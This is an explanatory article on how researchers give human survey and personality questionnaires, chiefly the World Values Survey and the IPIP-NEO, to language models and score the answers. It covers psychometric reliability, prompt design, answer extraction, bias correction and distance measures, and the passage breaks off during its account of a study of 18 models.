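# Giving Human Value and Personality Questionnaires to Language Models

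## What the World Values Survey and the IPIP-NEO measure in people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, and further training turns them into assistants that answer questions. Since the early 2020s, computer scientists, psychologists and political scientists have given them questionnaires written for people and treated the answers as evidence of a model's values or personality. Researchers often use two of these questionnaires. The World Values Survey (WVS) is a survey of beliefs and attitudes that national teams carry out in dozens of countries. The IPIP-NEO is a personality test that people mostly take online.

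An interviewer for the World Values Survey asks, "How important is God in your life?", and shows a card with numbers from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Someone taking the IPIP-NEO reads the phrase "Love large parties" and rates from 1 to 5 how well it describes them. Researchers usually give a model the question about God to learn which people's answers its own resembles, and the item about parties to learn whether it has something like a level of extraversion that is steady enough to show up in its conversations. Whether the items can serve these purposes depends partly on how they work in people, and the two instruments work quite differently.

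### The World Values Survey

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and a team at the University of Michigan started the World Values Survey in 1981, building on the European Values Study. According to the World Values Survey record of the seventh wave, most respondents answer face to face, and each national team draws a probability sample, in which every adult resident has a known chance of selection. Teams aim for an effective sample size (the size of a purely random sample with the same precision) of 1,200 in countries with more than two million inhabitants, 1,000 in smaller ones, and at least 1,500 in large and varied ones such as China or the United States. The World Values Survey brochure, however, specifies random samples only where they are possible.

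The World Values Survey master questionnaire requires interviewers to read every question exactly as printed and in the printed order, without rephrasing or explaining it. They tell respondents that there are no right or wrong answers. They record "don't know" as an answer if a respondent volunteers it, but never offer it. Anyone who gives the same questions to a model needs a substitute for each of these rules.

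The master questionnaire exists in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each country's team must translate it into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. The country table in the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German archive that helps manage the data, lists seven languages for the Philippines and only English for the United States. It also shows that Americans answered online or by telephone, and Australians, Japanese and New Zealanders by post.

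Papers on language models give different sizes for the World Values Survey, partly because the same data has had successive releases. Version 5.0 of the wave 7 file covers 64 countries and territories. Version 6.0 adds India and Uzbekistan, bringing the total to 66, with 97,220 respondents. A count of 92 comes from merging wave 7 with the European Values Study. The master questionnaire has 290 numbered questions, the last 31 of them on demographics such as age and schooling. The data file has 613 variables because it also includes interviewers' codes and computed indices.

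Wave 7 of the World Values Survey is labeled 2017–2022, but fieldwork ran from January 2017 in Bolivia to July 2023 in India. The American interviews took place in April and May 2017, so a study that compares a 2026 model with Americans in wave 7 is using answers from nine years earlier.

Wave 7 is still the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey, and the last one listed in the download menu on the survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page. The World Values Survey (2025) announced that wave 8 had begun in January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand, and would cover more than 80 countries. Some countries have already collected their samples, including Indonesia, with 2,306 respondents (WVS Indonesia, *The World Values Survey*). The European Values Study (2023) planned the joint European part for 2026–2027, and the first country began fieldwork only in December 2025 (European Values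 Study, *Survey 2026*).

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Researchers who want to place a model among countries often use only the ten questions behind a chart that Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel developed. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the chart's axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and its axis from survival to self-expression values measures how freely individuals plan their lives, independent of obligations to kin.

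The axes come from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind the correlations among many answers. International Futures' *World Value Survey Data*, the documentation of a forecasting model at the University of Denver, describes how analysts take national figures for the ten items, extract two factors, rotate them so that each item belongs mainly to one, and give every country a score on each factor. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the same ten items. The table below gives International Futures' correlations between each answer and a country's position on the axis, based on 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

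| Axis | Answer typical of the traditional or survival end | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | God is very important in the respondent's life | .91 |
| Traditional | Children should learn obedience and religious faith, more than independence and determination | .88 |
| Traditional | Abortion is never justifiable | .78 |
| Traditional | Strong national pride | .78 |
| Traditional | More respect for authority would be good | .72 |
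| Survival | Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and having a say | .86 |
| Survival | Not very happy | .81 |
| Survival | Homosexuality is never justifiable | .78 |
| Survival | Has not signed a petition and would not | .77 |
| Survival | One must be very careful in trusting people | .56 |

Two of the ten items are indices that combine several answers. For the item on children, the analyst counts mentions of religious faith and obedience and subtracts mentions of independence and determination. For the item on order and free speech, respondents choose their first and second priorities from four national goals. Two "materialist" choices (order and prices) score 1, two "postmaterialist" choices score 3, and one of each scores 2.

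The two axes explain more than 70% of the differences between countries on these ten items, according to a summary hosted by KTH, the Swedish technical university. The German science news service idw gives Egypt, Morocco and Qatar as examples of countries in the traditional and survival corner, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway as examples from the opposite corner. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page warns that the published maps are hand-drawn and approximate, so distances between points are better computed from the scores.

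A more important limit is that all these correlations hold between countries. Countries where God matters a great deal also have strong national pride, but a devout person is not necessarily prouder of their country than a less devout neighbour. The map locates societies, so an analyst who places a language model on it is treating a single respondent as if it were a country. The model also has no nationality and no record of signing petitions, so at least two of its ten answers have to be guesses, refusals or role-play.

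The raw answers to the question about God show how a survey describes a population. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes the counts by country. In Egypt in 2018, 1,161 of 1,200 respondents chose 10 (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2023). In Vietnam in 2019–2020, 183 of 1,200 did (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024). The most common Vietnamese answer was 5, with 272 people, and another 117 chose 1. These are unweighted counts of people interviewed, not estimates for the whole population. Each country's result is an answer distribution, the share of people who chose each option. A single average would hide how widely the Vietnamese answers vary. The question separates the two countries sharply but hardly separates one Egyptian from another, since nearly all of them gave the same answer. An item like that would be nearly useless in a personality test, which is meant to tell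 individuals apart.

### The IPIP-NEO

IPIP stands for International Personality Item Pool, a public collection that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg led until his death. It contains more than 3,000 items and 250 scales, which anyone may copy, change or translate without permission or payment. NEO refers to the NEO-PI-R, a copyrighted inventory of 240 items. The IPIP-NEO is a free substitute for it.

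The IPIP-NEO measures the Big Five, five broad traits that personality psychologists derived by factor-analysing how people describe themselves and others. Neuroticism is a readiness to feel anxious, angry or low. Extraversion covers sociability, energy and assertiveness, and openness to experience covers imagination, curiosity and interest in art and ideas. Agreeable people are trusting and cooperative, and conscientious people are orderly, dutiful and disciplined. Each trait has six narrower facets, 30 in all. Gregariousness, for instance, is a facet of extraversion, and *High sensitivity groups with distinct personality patterns* describes high scorers on it as people who enjoy crowds and big social gatherings. The full IPIP-NEO has 300 items, ten per facet, and shorter forms have 120 and 60.

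In the 120-item form, four answers from 1 to 5 add up to a facet score between 4 and 20, and the trait score is the average of its six facet scores (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019, *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality (IPIP-NEO-120)*). For reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait, the scorer first subtracts the answer from 6. The Gregariousness facet has two forward-keyed items, "Love large parties" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", and two reverse-keyed ones, "Prefer to be alone" and "Avoid crowds". A sociable person might answer 5, 4, 2 and 1, which become 5, 4, 4 and 5 after the subtraction and add up to a facet score of 18.

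Someone who answers 5 to every item scores 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 on gregariousness, exactly the midpoint, because the two reverse-keyed items cancel the other two. Test makers mix the keys so that acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, pushes the score towards the middle instead of being mistaken for a trait. This protection varies by facet. All four anxiety items are forward-keyed ("Worry about things" is one), so the same person scores 20 out of 20 for anxiety.

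A score of 18 means little until someone compares it with other people's scores. Respondents already compare themselves with others when they answer. On the 60-item form that Maples, Williamson and colleagues present in *The IPIP-NEO-60*, they must describe themselves as they are now, relative to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. The comparison groups for scores are very large, but nobody sampled them the way WVS teams sample a country. *Machine‐Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality* draws on 619,150 people who took the 120-item form on the web and 328,306 who took the long form. They are volunteers, so a percentile based on them gives a person's rank among people who chose to take a free personality test.

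A few other instruments appear in the same literature. The Big Five Inventory covers the same five traits with 44 short phrases. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people and say how much they resemble each one. Their answers yield scores on ten basic values, such as security and achievement. The European Social Survey (2023) uses a 21-item version. Hofstede's Values Survey Module compares matched groups from different countries on dimensions such as individualism, and Hofstede did not intend it for scoring individuals.

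### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test first by its reliability, meaning how consistent its results are. One check is to have the same people take it twice, some weeks apart, and see whether they come out in about the same order. Another needs only one sitting and looks at whether the items of a scale go together. The usual figure for that is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends on two quantities, the number of items $k$ and their average correlation with one another $\bar r$ (after flipping the reverse-keyed ones):

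$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

If items correlate at 0.3 on average, alpha is 0.46 for two items, 0.63 for the four items of a facet, and 0.91 for the 24 items of a whole trait. Much of a long test's high alpha therefore comes from its length, and real tests show this effect. *Narcissism and self-esteem* reports alphas of .69 to .94 for long NEO inventories across several samples, .78 to .85 for the Big Five Inventory, and .36 to .65 for a ten-item test. Kajonius and Johnson found an average of .78 for the four-item facets of the IPIP-NEO, with four of the thirty below .70.

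Alpha also depends on the group of people taking the test. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* reports alphas of .68 to .88 for the 120-item form among prison inmates and .75 to .86 among a group of workers. A high alpha does not show that the scale measures what it is meant to measure. If many respondents agree with whatever they read, their answers to the four anxiety items will rise and fall together, and alpha will go up even if no one is anxious.

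A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists collect several kinds of evidence for this, including convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same trait. *Beyond Words* cites a sample of 501 people in which scores on the 120-item IPIP-NEO correlated with the matching NEO-PI-R scores at between .76 (agreeableness) and .87 (neuroticism). Such strong agreement would be expected, since the IPIP-NEO was built to imitate the NEO-PI-R. But both tests rely on self-report, so a person with a mistaken self-image would get the same mistaken result on both.

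Discriminant validity requires that measures of different traits not agree too much, and the IPIP-NEO does less well on this in places. In Kajonius and Johnson's factor analysis, the facet of dutifulness, officially part of conscientiousness, had a loading of .46 on conscientiousness and .44 on agreeableness, so judging by the answers it belongs about equally to both. (A loading is roughly the strength of the tie between a facet and a factor.) *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* argues that Big Five tests do not rest on five dimensions. If a single trait lay behind a set of items, whatever raised the answers to one should never lower the answers to another. In the very large IPIP-NEO data set, this pattern breaks often enough to see by eye. The five-trait structure, which studies of language models tend to take as given, is therefore still open to dispute among people who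 study humans.

A test has criterion validity if it predicts something outside itself. The standard example in people is that those who score higher on conscientiousness tend to get somewhat better job performance ratings, with correlations of around 0.2. A supervisor's rating or a record of absences is a stronger check than a self-report because someone else produces it. *Determining the interconnection between personality and physical activity on perceived stress* used the IPIP-NEO to predict how stressed people feel, but respondents also reported their own stress, so a tendency to answer gloomily could raise both scores.

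Before comparing two groups of people, researchers need to establish measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both. Suppose two people are equally sociable, but one lives in a city where large parties are common and the other in a village where nobody holds them. The villager may well give "Love large parties" a lower number, and the item then understates the villager's extraversion. Statisticians test for invariance in steps. They check that the items group into the same factors in both places, then that each item is tied to its factor equally strongly, and then that people with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average. Researchers can safely compare the two groups' average scores only if the test passes all three steps.

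Bou Malham (2017), in *Investigating the Structure and Functions of Worldview Assumptions*, shows how much work it takes to establish that a questionnaire measures the same thing in different countries. Bou Malham gave Americans 179 statements about the nature of the world, found six factors in their answers, and then put that structure through increasingly strict invariance tests in Lebanon, Singapore and India. It passed, but that result does not apply to other questionnaires. Political scientists still argue about whether the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map would pass in every country on it. Refusing to sign a petition, for example, may express one attitude in Stockholm and another in a country where signing can lead to a visit from the police. Comparing people with a language model requires the same kind of check, which the samples described here cannot provide because they are all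 human.

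## How a questionnaire is given to a language model and scored

To give a questionnaire to a language model, a researcher turns each item into a prompt, the text the model receives, and converts the model's response into a number. According to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), the field has no standard way of doing this. Two research teams may both report giving a model the World Values Survey but differ in how they worded the items, how many they showed the model at once, what they accepted as an answer and what they counted as a respondent. Some of these choices shift a score slightly, while others change what it measures.

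### Choosing and rewriting items

Personality researchers mostly keep the original wording of the items. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) kept the exact wording of the 300-item IPIP-NEO in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) did the same in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* because they wanted to compare models with people who had taken the same test.

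Survey questions need more work because many ask about a life that the model does not have. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, left out the World Values Survey's questions on income, health and personal experience because models would probably refuse to answer them. To reduce refusals further, Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life", so the first prompt asks how important family is in human life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not important at all). Dropping questions that were missing in some languages left 143 prompts.

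With the new wording, the model answers a general question, while people in the survey answered about their own lives. This makes the answers harder to compare, because someone can think religion is very important in human life but not in their own.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a thesis based on tests of Google's PaLM models in 2022, kept "your life" but changed the format of many questions. Survey respondents look at a list of groups and name any they would not like as neighbours. PaLM got one group at a time ("Would you not like to have immigrants as neighbours?") and had to answer yes or no, whereas a person can leave a group unmentioned. When asked whether abortion is justifiable, people picked a number from 1 to 10, while PaLM got four phrases from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Johnson then reduced both sets of answers to two categories, because PaLM's probabilities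 over ten options were too erratic to use. This loses much of the detail, since someone who leans only slightly towards one side counts the same as someone at the end of the scale.

### Writing the prompt

The simplest prompts look like multiple-choice exam questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. Each prompt consists of the question, the options on separate lines, each labeled with a capital letter, and the word "Answer" followed by a colon. The most likely continuation should then be one of the letters.

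Serapio-García and colleagues built a longer prompt, with an instruction to respond in a way that matches a short self-description (one begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), followed by an introduction to the statement and then the rating scale. They wrote 50 self-descriptions, five introductions and five wordings of the scale, which makes 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 versions of every item. They needed this variety because reliability and validity are calculated from differences between respondents, and one model with one fixed prompt gives only one score per trait. But the self-descriptions are a mild form of persona instruction, so the answers no longer show what the model does without one.

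A researcher can label the answer options with letters or numbers or print only their text, and can list them in the original order or reversed. "Don't know" is awkward to present because World Values Survey interviewers accept it but never offer it. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, printed it as a lettered option like any other. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package for trying such variants systematically. It can remove "don't know", reverse the options, add or delete a middle category, and insert typing errors.

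### One conversation or many

A researcher can start a new conversation for every item, ask the items one after another in the same conversation, or put the whole questionnaire into one prompt. Kreutner and colleagues compared these methods by counting tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes, for 16 questions to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Separate conversations took 16 calls to the model and 4,288 input tokens. A single conversation also took 16 calls but used 8,216 input tokens, because each call had to include the conversation so far. Putting all the questions in one prompt took one call and 723 input tokens.

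Serapio-García and colleagues gave each item in a new conversation so that no answer could influence another. They argue that when items share a conversation, each answer is influenced by all the earlier ones, and the order of the items is likely to bias the results. Libovický instead kept all the items in one conversation, to find out whether a model's answers are consistent with one another in the way a person's are.

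If a researcher asks each item 100 times in fresh conversations and draws the answers at random, nothing connects the tenth answer to "Love large parties" with the tenth answer to "Avoid crowds", so any correlation between the two sets of answers would be an accident. Asking all the items in a single conversation connects the answers, but a model that merely tends to repeat earlier numbers will also look consistent. Using the 1,250 prompt versions can avoid both problems. Within each version, every item appears with the same self-description, introduction and scale wording, so a researcher can match answers by version even though the model never saw two items together.

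### Ways of obtaining an answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. Researchers can take the model's answer from the probabilities before the model generates any text, from the first token it generates, or from several paragraphs of output.

| Way of obtaining an answer | What the provider must supply | What one prompt yields |
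|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Probabilities for all the option labels | A share for each option |
| Generated number or letter | Text, and ideally a way to restrict the output | One option |
| Reasoning, then an answer | Text, at greater length | An argument and one option |
| Free text, classified afterwards | Text, plus a second model or a person to classify it | A passage and one option |
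| Percentages written by the model | Text | A share for each option |

**Next-token probabilities.** Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this method on 1,498 questions from American opinion polls, and many later studies copied it. The researcher takes the probability $p(o)$ of each option's label, ignores all other tokens, and rescales so that the options add up to 1:

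$$P(o)=\frac{p(o)}{\sum_{o'}p(o')}$$

Rescaling can hide how unlikely a model was to start its reply with an answer letter. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.01, and other openings such as "I" or "As" 0.96, the rescaled probabilities are 75% for A and 25% for B, even though the model had only a 4% chance of starting with either letter. Ahnert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the most likely first token does not always match the answer a model goes on to write. One remedy they tried is to start the model's reply with "My answer is" and read the probabilities after that.

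The other difficulty is that researchers can't always see every token's probability. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can see them all, but OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it. The limit had risen to 20 by the time Ahnert and colleagues ran their comparison. When an answer option was missing from the five, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave it either the smallest probability on the list or the total probability left for unlisted tokens, whichever was smaller.

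The researcher can let the model **generate a number or letter** and look for the answer in its text. Meyer and colleagues restricted their 46 open models to valid answers, and used a pattern-matching rule to find a number in the replies of ten proprietary models. The result depends on how the software picks tokens. If "agree" has a probability of 0.55 and "disagree" 0.45, greedy decoding returns "agree" every time, while plain sampling returns it about 55 times in 100.

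Most sampling alters the model's probabilities, though. Libovický used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likelier tokens and would turn a 55% to 45% split into about 57% to 43%. Libovický also used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If two options had probabilities of 92% and 8%, the second would never appear. Libovický's overview of 25 earlier studies lists five that read off probabilities, three that decoded greedily, and seven that drew just one random answer per question, which is too few to show a distribution.

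**Reasoning before answering.** The prompt asks for a justification and then a number. Models trained to reason do something like this whatever the method, so Ahnert and colleagues read their token probabilities only after the reasoning had ended. By that point the text may have settled the matter. The overall probability of an option is an average over all the arguments $r$ that the model might have produced:

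$$P(o)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(o\mid r)$$

A model that argues for "agree" in six runs out of ten and for "disagree" in the other four may still assign nearly all the probability to one answer letter at the end of each run. The probabilities from a single run therefore don't show the 60–40 split, and the researcher has to sample many complete arguments to estimate it.

**Free text.** The model answers in its own words, and a classifier then assigns the passage to one of the options. This method comes closest to what chatbot users see. But the classifier can make mistakes, and researchers have to decide how to score a passage that weighs several considerations without taking a side. In the tests by Ahnert and colleagues, the same model wrote and classified each passage.

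**Written percentages.** A model can also write out a percentage for each option. Ahnert and colleagues found that these percentages matched the answers of population groups well, and that restricting a model to valid options generally beat first-token probabilities. But they had told the models to predict how particular Americans and Germans would answer. The methods that did this well may not be the best for measuring a model's answers when it isn't predicting someone else's.

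### What counts as a respondent

Meyer and colleagues treat each of their 56 models as one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues treat each version of the prompt as a respondent and get 1,250 from a single model. Libovický treats each conversation as a respondent. Researchers who work with next-token probabilities usually have no individual respondents. Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues, for example, compare the probability a model gives each option with the share of people who chose it, so one model stands in for a whole population.

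These choices matter most for reliability. If the respondents are different models, a high Cronbach's alpha means that some models score consistently higher than others. If they are versions of a prompt given to one model, it means that some self-descriptions consistently raise that model's scores. An author could report either figure as the reliability of the IPIP-NEO in language models, even though one can be high while the other is low. Only the first reflects lasting differences between models, which are more like differences between people.

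### Refusals

Polls often have a "refused" category, which Santurkar and colleagues treat separately from the substantive options. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "agree", 0.10 to "disagree" and 0.10 to "refused", the refusal rate is 0.10/0.50, or 20%, and the opinion distribution is 75% "agree" and 25% "disagree". The two figures are best reported together, because a 75–25 split is less informative if the model mostly refuses. If the final option doesn't fit the order of the others, such as "about the same", they assign it the average of the other options' values.

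Written answers can be harder to sort. Durmus and colleagues print a model's reply to a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model picked "Depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it does not have personal beliefs on such issues. Someone who records only the letter would score this as a moderate moral opinion, while someone who reads the whole reply would score it as something closer to a refusal. Restricting the output to valid options only hides this ambiguity, because a model that would have declined now has to choose. Libovický's change to "human life" also lowers the refusal count, but it does so by changing the question.

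### From answers to a trait score

Researchers calculate a model's IPIP-NEO scores the same way as a person's, and the model gets a score between 1 and 5 on each trait.

Meyer and colleagues take one more step, to separate a trait from response bias. They average the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed items separately, before any reversal, and call the two averages $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$. A trait pushes these averages apart, and a habit of choosing high numbers lifts both. On a scale with midpoint $m$, the estimates are

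$$\text{trait}=m+\tfrac12(\bar R_f-\bar R_r),\qquad \text{bias}=\tfrac12(\bar R_f+\bar R_r)-m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items for neuroticism and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, slightly above the midpoint of 3. Its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8, twice the trait estimate's distance from the midpoint. The ordinary score would also be 3.4 if the test had equal numbers of both kinds of item. The long IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items, so the ordinary score is 3.48, and the extra 0.08 is bias. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, the model would score 4.2, and no one could tell from the data that 0.8 of that was bias.

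The formulas assume that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item, and they measure only a tendency towards one end of the scale. A model that always picks 3 gets a bias of zero and a trait score at the midpoint, so the formulas can't distinguish it from a careful respondent of average temperament.

### A worked example with two options

Most World Values Survey questions have no reverse-keyed version, but a researcher can swap the answer options instead. In this invented example, a model reads a statement and chooses between "agree" and "disagree".

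| | Probability of label A | Probability of "agree" |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" is A, "disagree" is B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Disagree" is A, "agree" is B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 |

In both orders the model gives the higher probability to whichever option is labelled A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure this A-bias as the average probability of label A minus 1 divided by the number of options, the share A would get if labels made no difference. Here the A-bias is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. They call the average over the possible orders the adjusted response, which here is 0.55 for "agree". The model thus leans towards agreeing by 0.05 and towards A by 0.15. In the first order the two add up (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.70), and in the second the A-bias is subtracted (0.50 + 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.40).

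Now suppose that 80% of people agree. The gap between the model and people is 0.10 in the first order, 0.40 in the second and 0.25 after averaging. A researcher would report a close match after trying only the first order, but a large mismatch after trying only the second. Greedy decoding makes the difference between orders larger, because the model outputs "agree" every time in one order and "disagree" every time in the other.

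Averaging is a sensible correction, but the model didn't produce a probability of 0.55 for either prompt. The example also doesn't show whether the letter A or the first position makes the model more likely to choose an option, because A comes first in both prompts. To separate the two effects, the researcher would need prompts that list the option labelled A second. Questions with more options also have many more possible orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran every order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For OpenAI's models, which charged for each query, they ran no more than 50.

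Johnson corrected for favoured answers in another way, after averaging over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question. PaLM gave high probability to phrases such as "very important" almost regardless of the question. Johnson estimated how probable each phrase was in a neutral context, divided the model's probabilities by those figures and rescaled the results. For the invented model, with neutral figures of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, this gives "agree" a probability of about 0.56 in the first order and 0.55 in the second, which removes nearly all of the discrepancy. The correction works this well here only because the neutral figures are exactly right. The thesis also describes a version that replaces the model's general tendency to choose each phrase with the tendency found in the human survey. This version would be hard to defend in a study of resemblance, because it moves the model's answers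 towards the human data they will be compared with.

### Measuring the distance from people

For each question, the researcher calculates how far the model's answer distribution is from that of a human population. The human distribution may include survey weights, which correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

The simplest measure is the **squared difference of means**. Libovický puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts the human average from the model's, squares the result and averages over all questions. This measure is appealing partly because it works with a single answer per question, but it ignores everything about a distribution except its average.

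**Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares the distributions option by option. With $P$ for people and $Q$ for the model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when the model gives very little probability to an answer that many people choose. One of the larger PaLM models gave a probability of 0.5% to the answer that abortion is always justifiable, which 12% of French respondents chose. That answer alone adds 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.005) ≈ 0.38 to the divergence. Johnson preferred the measure because of this sensitivity to minority views. If the model never gives an answer that some people give, the divergence is infinite, which can easily happen by chance when a researcher draws only a few samples from the model.

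The order of $P$ and $Q$ also matters. Johnson puts the human answers first, which penalises a model for missing answers that people give. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the model's answers first, which penalises it for giving answers that are rare among people. For the invented model with 55% agreement and a public with 80%, the first order gives 0.14 and the second gives 0.16.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** removes both nuisances by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

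$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is the same in either order and always finite. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and Durmus and colleagues report 1 minus that distance as the similarity between a model and a country.

**Wasserstein distance** treats the distributions as piles of earth and asks how much work it takes to turn one into the other, counting both how much has to move and how far. For answers numbered from 1 to $N$, it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares, where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below $k$:

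$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

With two options, this is the difference in agreement, which is 0.25 for the adjusted response. The measures diverge on longer scales. The table gives three invented cases on a five-point scale.

| People | Model | Squared difference of means (0–1 scale) | KL divergence | JS divergence (base 2) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
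| Half answer 1, half answer 5 | Always 3 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 2 |
| All answer 1 | Always 2 | 0.06 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| All answer 1 | Always 5 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 4 |

The split population has a mean of 3, so a model that always answers 3 matches the mean exactly, even though nobody in the population gave that answer. The other three measures all show a difference. In the remaining two rows, Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence are the same for a near miss as for an answer at the opposite end of the scale, because they depend only on the probability of each option and ignore the order of the options. Of the measures that compare whole distributions, only Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the answers are, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose it for opinion polls. It assumes that neighbouring answers are equally far apart, so that the step from "very happy"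 to "rather happy" counts as much as the step from "rather happy" to "not very happy". It makes no sense for questions whose options have no order, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence for their census questions, which were mostly of that kind.

Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into an alignment score by dividing it by its largest possible value, $N-1$, subtracting the result from 1 and averaging over questions. The score runs from 0 to 1. On a five-point scale, every answer is within two steps of 3, so a model that always answers 3 scores at least 0.5 with any population. An alignment of 0.7 or 0.8 therefore means little unless researchers know what such a model, or one that answers at random, would score on the same questions.

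All four measures also treat each question separately. People who give a certain answer to one question often give a certain answer to another, and a model could reproduce the distribution of answers to every question while getting all of these relationships wrong. Libovický therefore calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across people and across runs of the model, and measures how much the two tables of correlations differ. This requires sets of answers that belong together, so a researcher who asked each question in a fresh conversation, with nothing to link the conversations, cannot calculate the correlations afterwards.

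## The view that validated questionnaires can measure a model's personality

Anyone can calculate a trait score from any set of answers, even random ones, so calculating a score doesn't show what it means. Researchers hold roughly four views on its meaning. The most optimistic is that the score measures the model's personality, provided the answers pass the checks that psychologists apply to tests for people. The other three are that scores mostly reflect the answer format, that they repeat a self-description the model learned in training, and that they show whose values the model shares.

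The case for this view starts with how psychologists measure personality in people. They can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it because people who say they love large parties also agree with similar statements, score high on other extraversion tests and report more positive emotions. None of this evidence refers to a brain, a childhood or an inner life, so researchers can look for it in anything that answers questionnaires. If a model's answers provide the same evidence, a critic who still rejects its score needs an objection that doesn't apply equally to the human test. These checks are a real test, since some models fail them badly.

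### Why a model might have traits to measure

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Psychometrics* that the text language models learn from contains "sediments" of the personalities, values and biases of countless authors, and that a model inevitably absorbs some of them. They call the result psychological traits only "metaphorically speaking", and they warn against treating prediction machines as people. Their concern is practical, because people use language models to help sort job applications and flag toxic posts, where an absorbed bias could hurt someone whether or not it is called a psychological trait.

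The researchers tested openly available models related to BERT, an older design that classifies text instead of chatting. For each item, the model estimated how likely each answer was to follow from the statement, and they combined these probabilities into scores. All six English-language models scored high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism. On a questionnaire about moral norms, the models scored higher on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has versions with "he" and "she", and one model, DeBERTa, had a noticeably higher achievement score with "he".

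That last comparison is informative even if DeBERTa has no values, because only the pronouns changed. The personality profiles are harder to interpret. Pellert and colleagues say that the reliability and validity of such scores, and their link to a model's behaviour, still need study. The main sign of consistency they report is that the models did not give high probability to both "totally agree" and "totally disagree". They explain why a model might have traits, but they don't show that a questionnaire measures those traits.

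### Putting 18 models through the checks

Serapio-García and colleagues set out to supply the missing tests. They posted their study in 2023 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. It covers 18 models: versions of Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's models, and three from OpenAI, the newest being the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Six are base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve also had instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks.

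Every model answered 419 items: 300 from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the Big Five Inventory, and 75 from 11 scales on mood, aggression, values and creativity. It answered each item under the 1,250 prompt versions, 25 wordings for each of 50 short biographies, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. Treating each version as a simulated person lets the researchers check whether those who score high on one test also score high on another.

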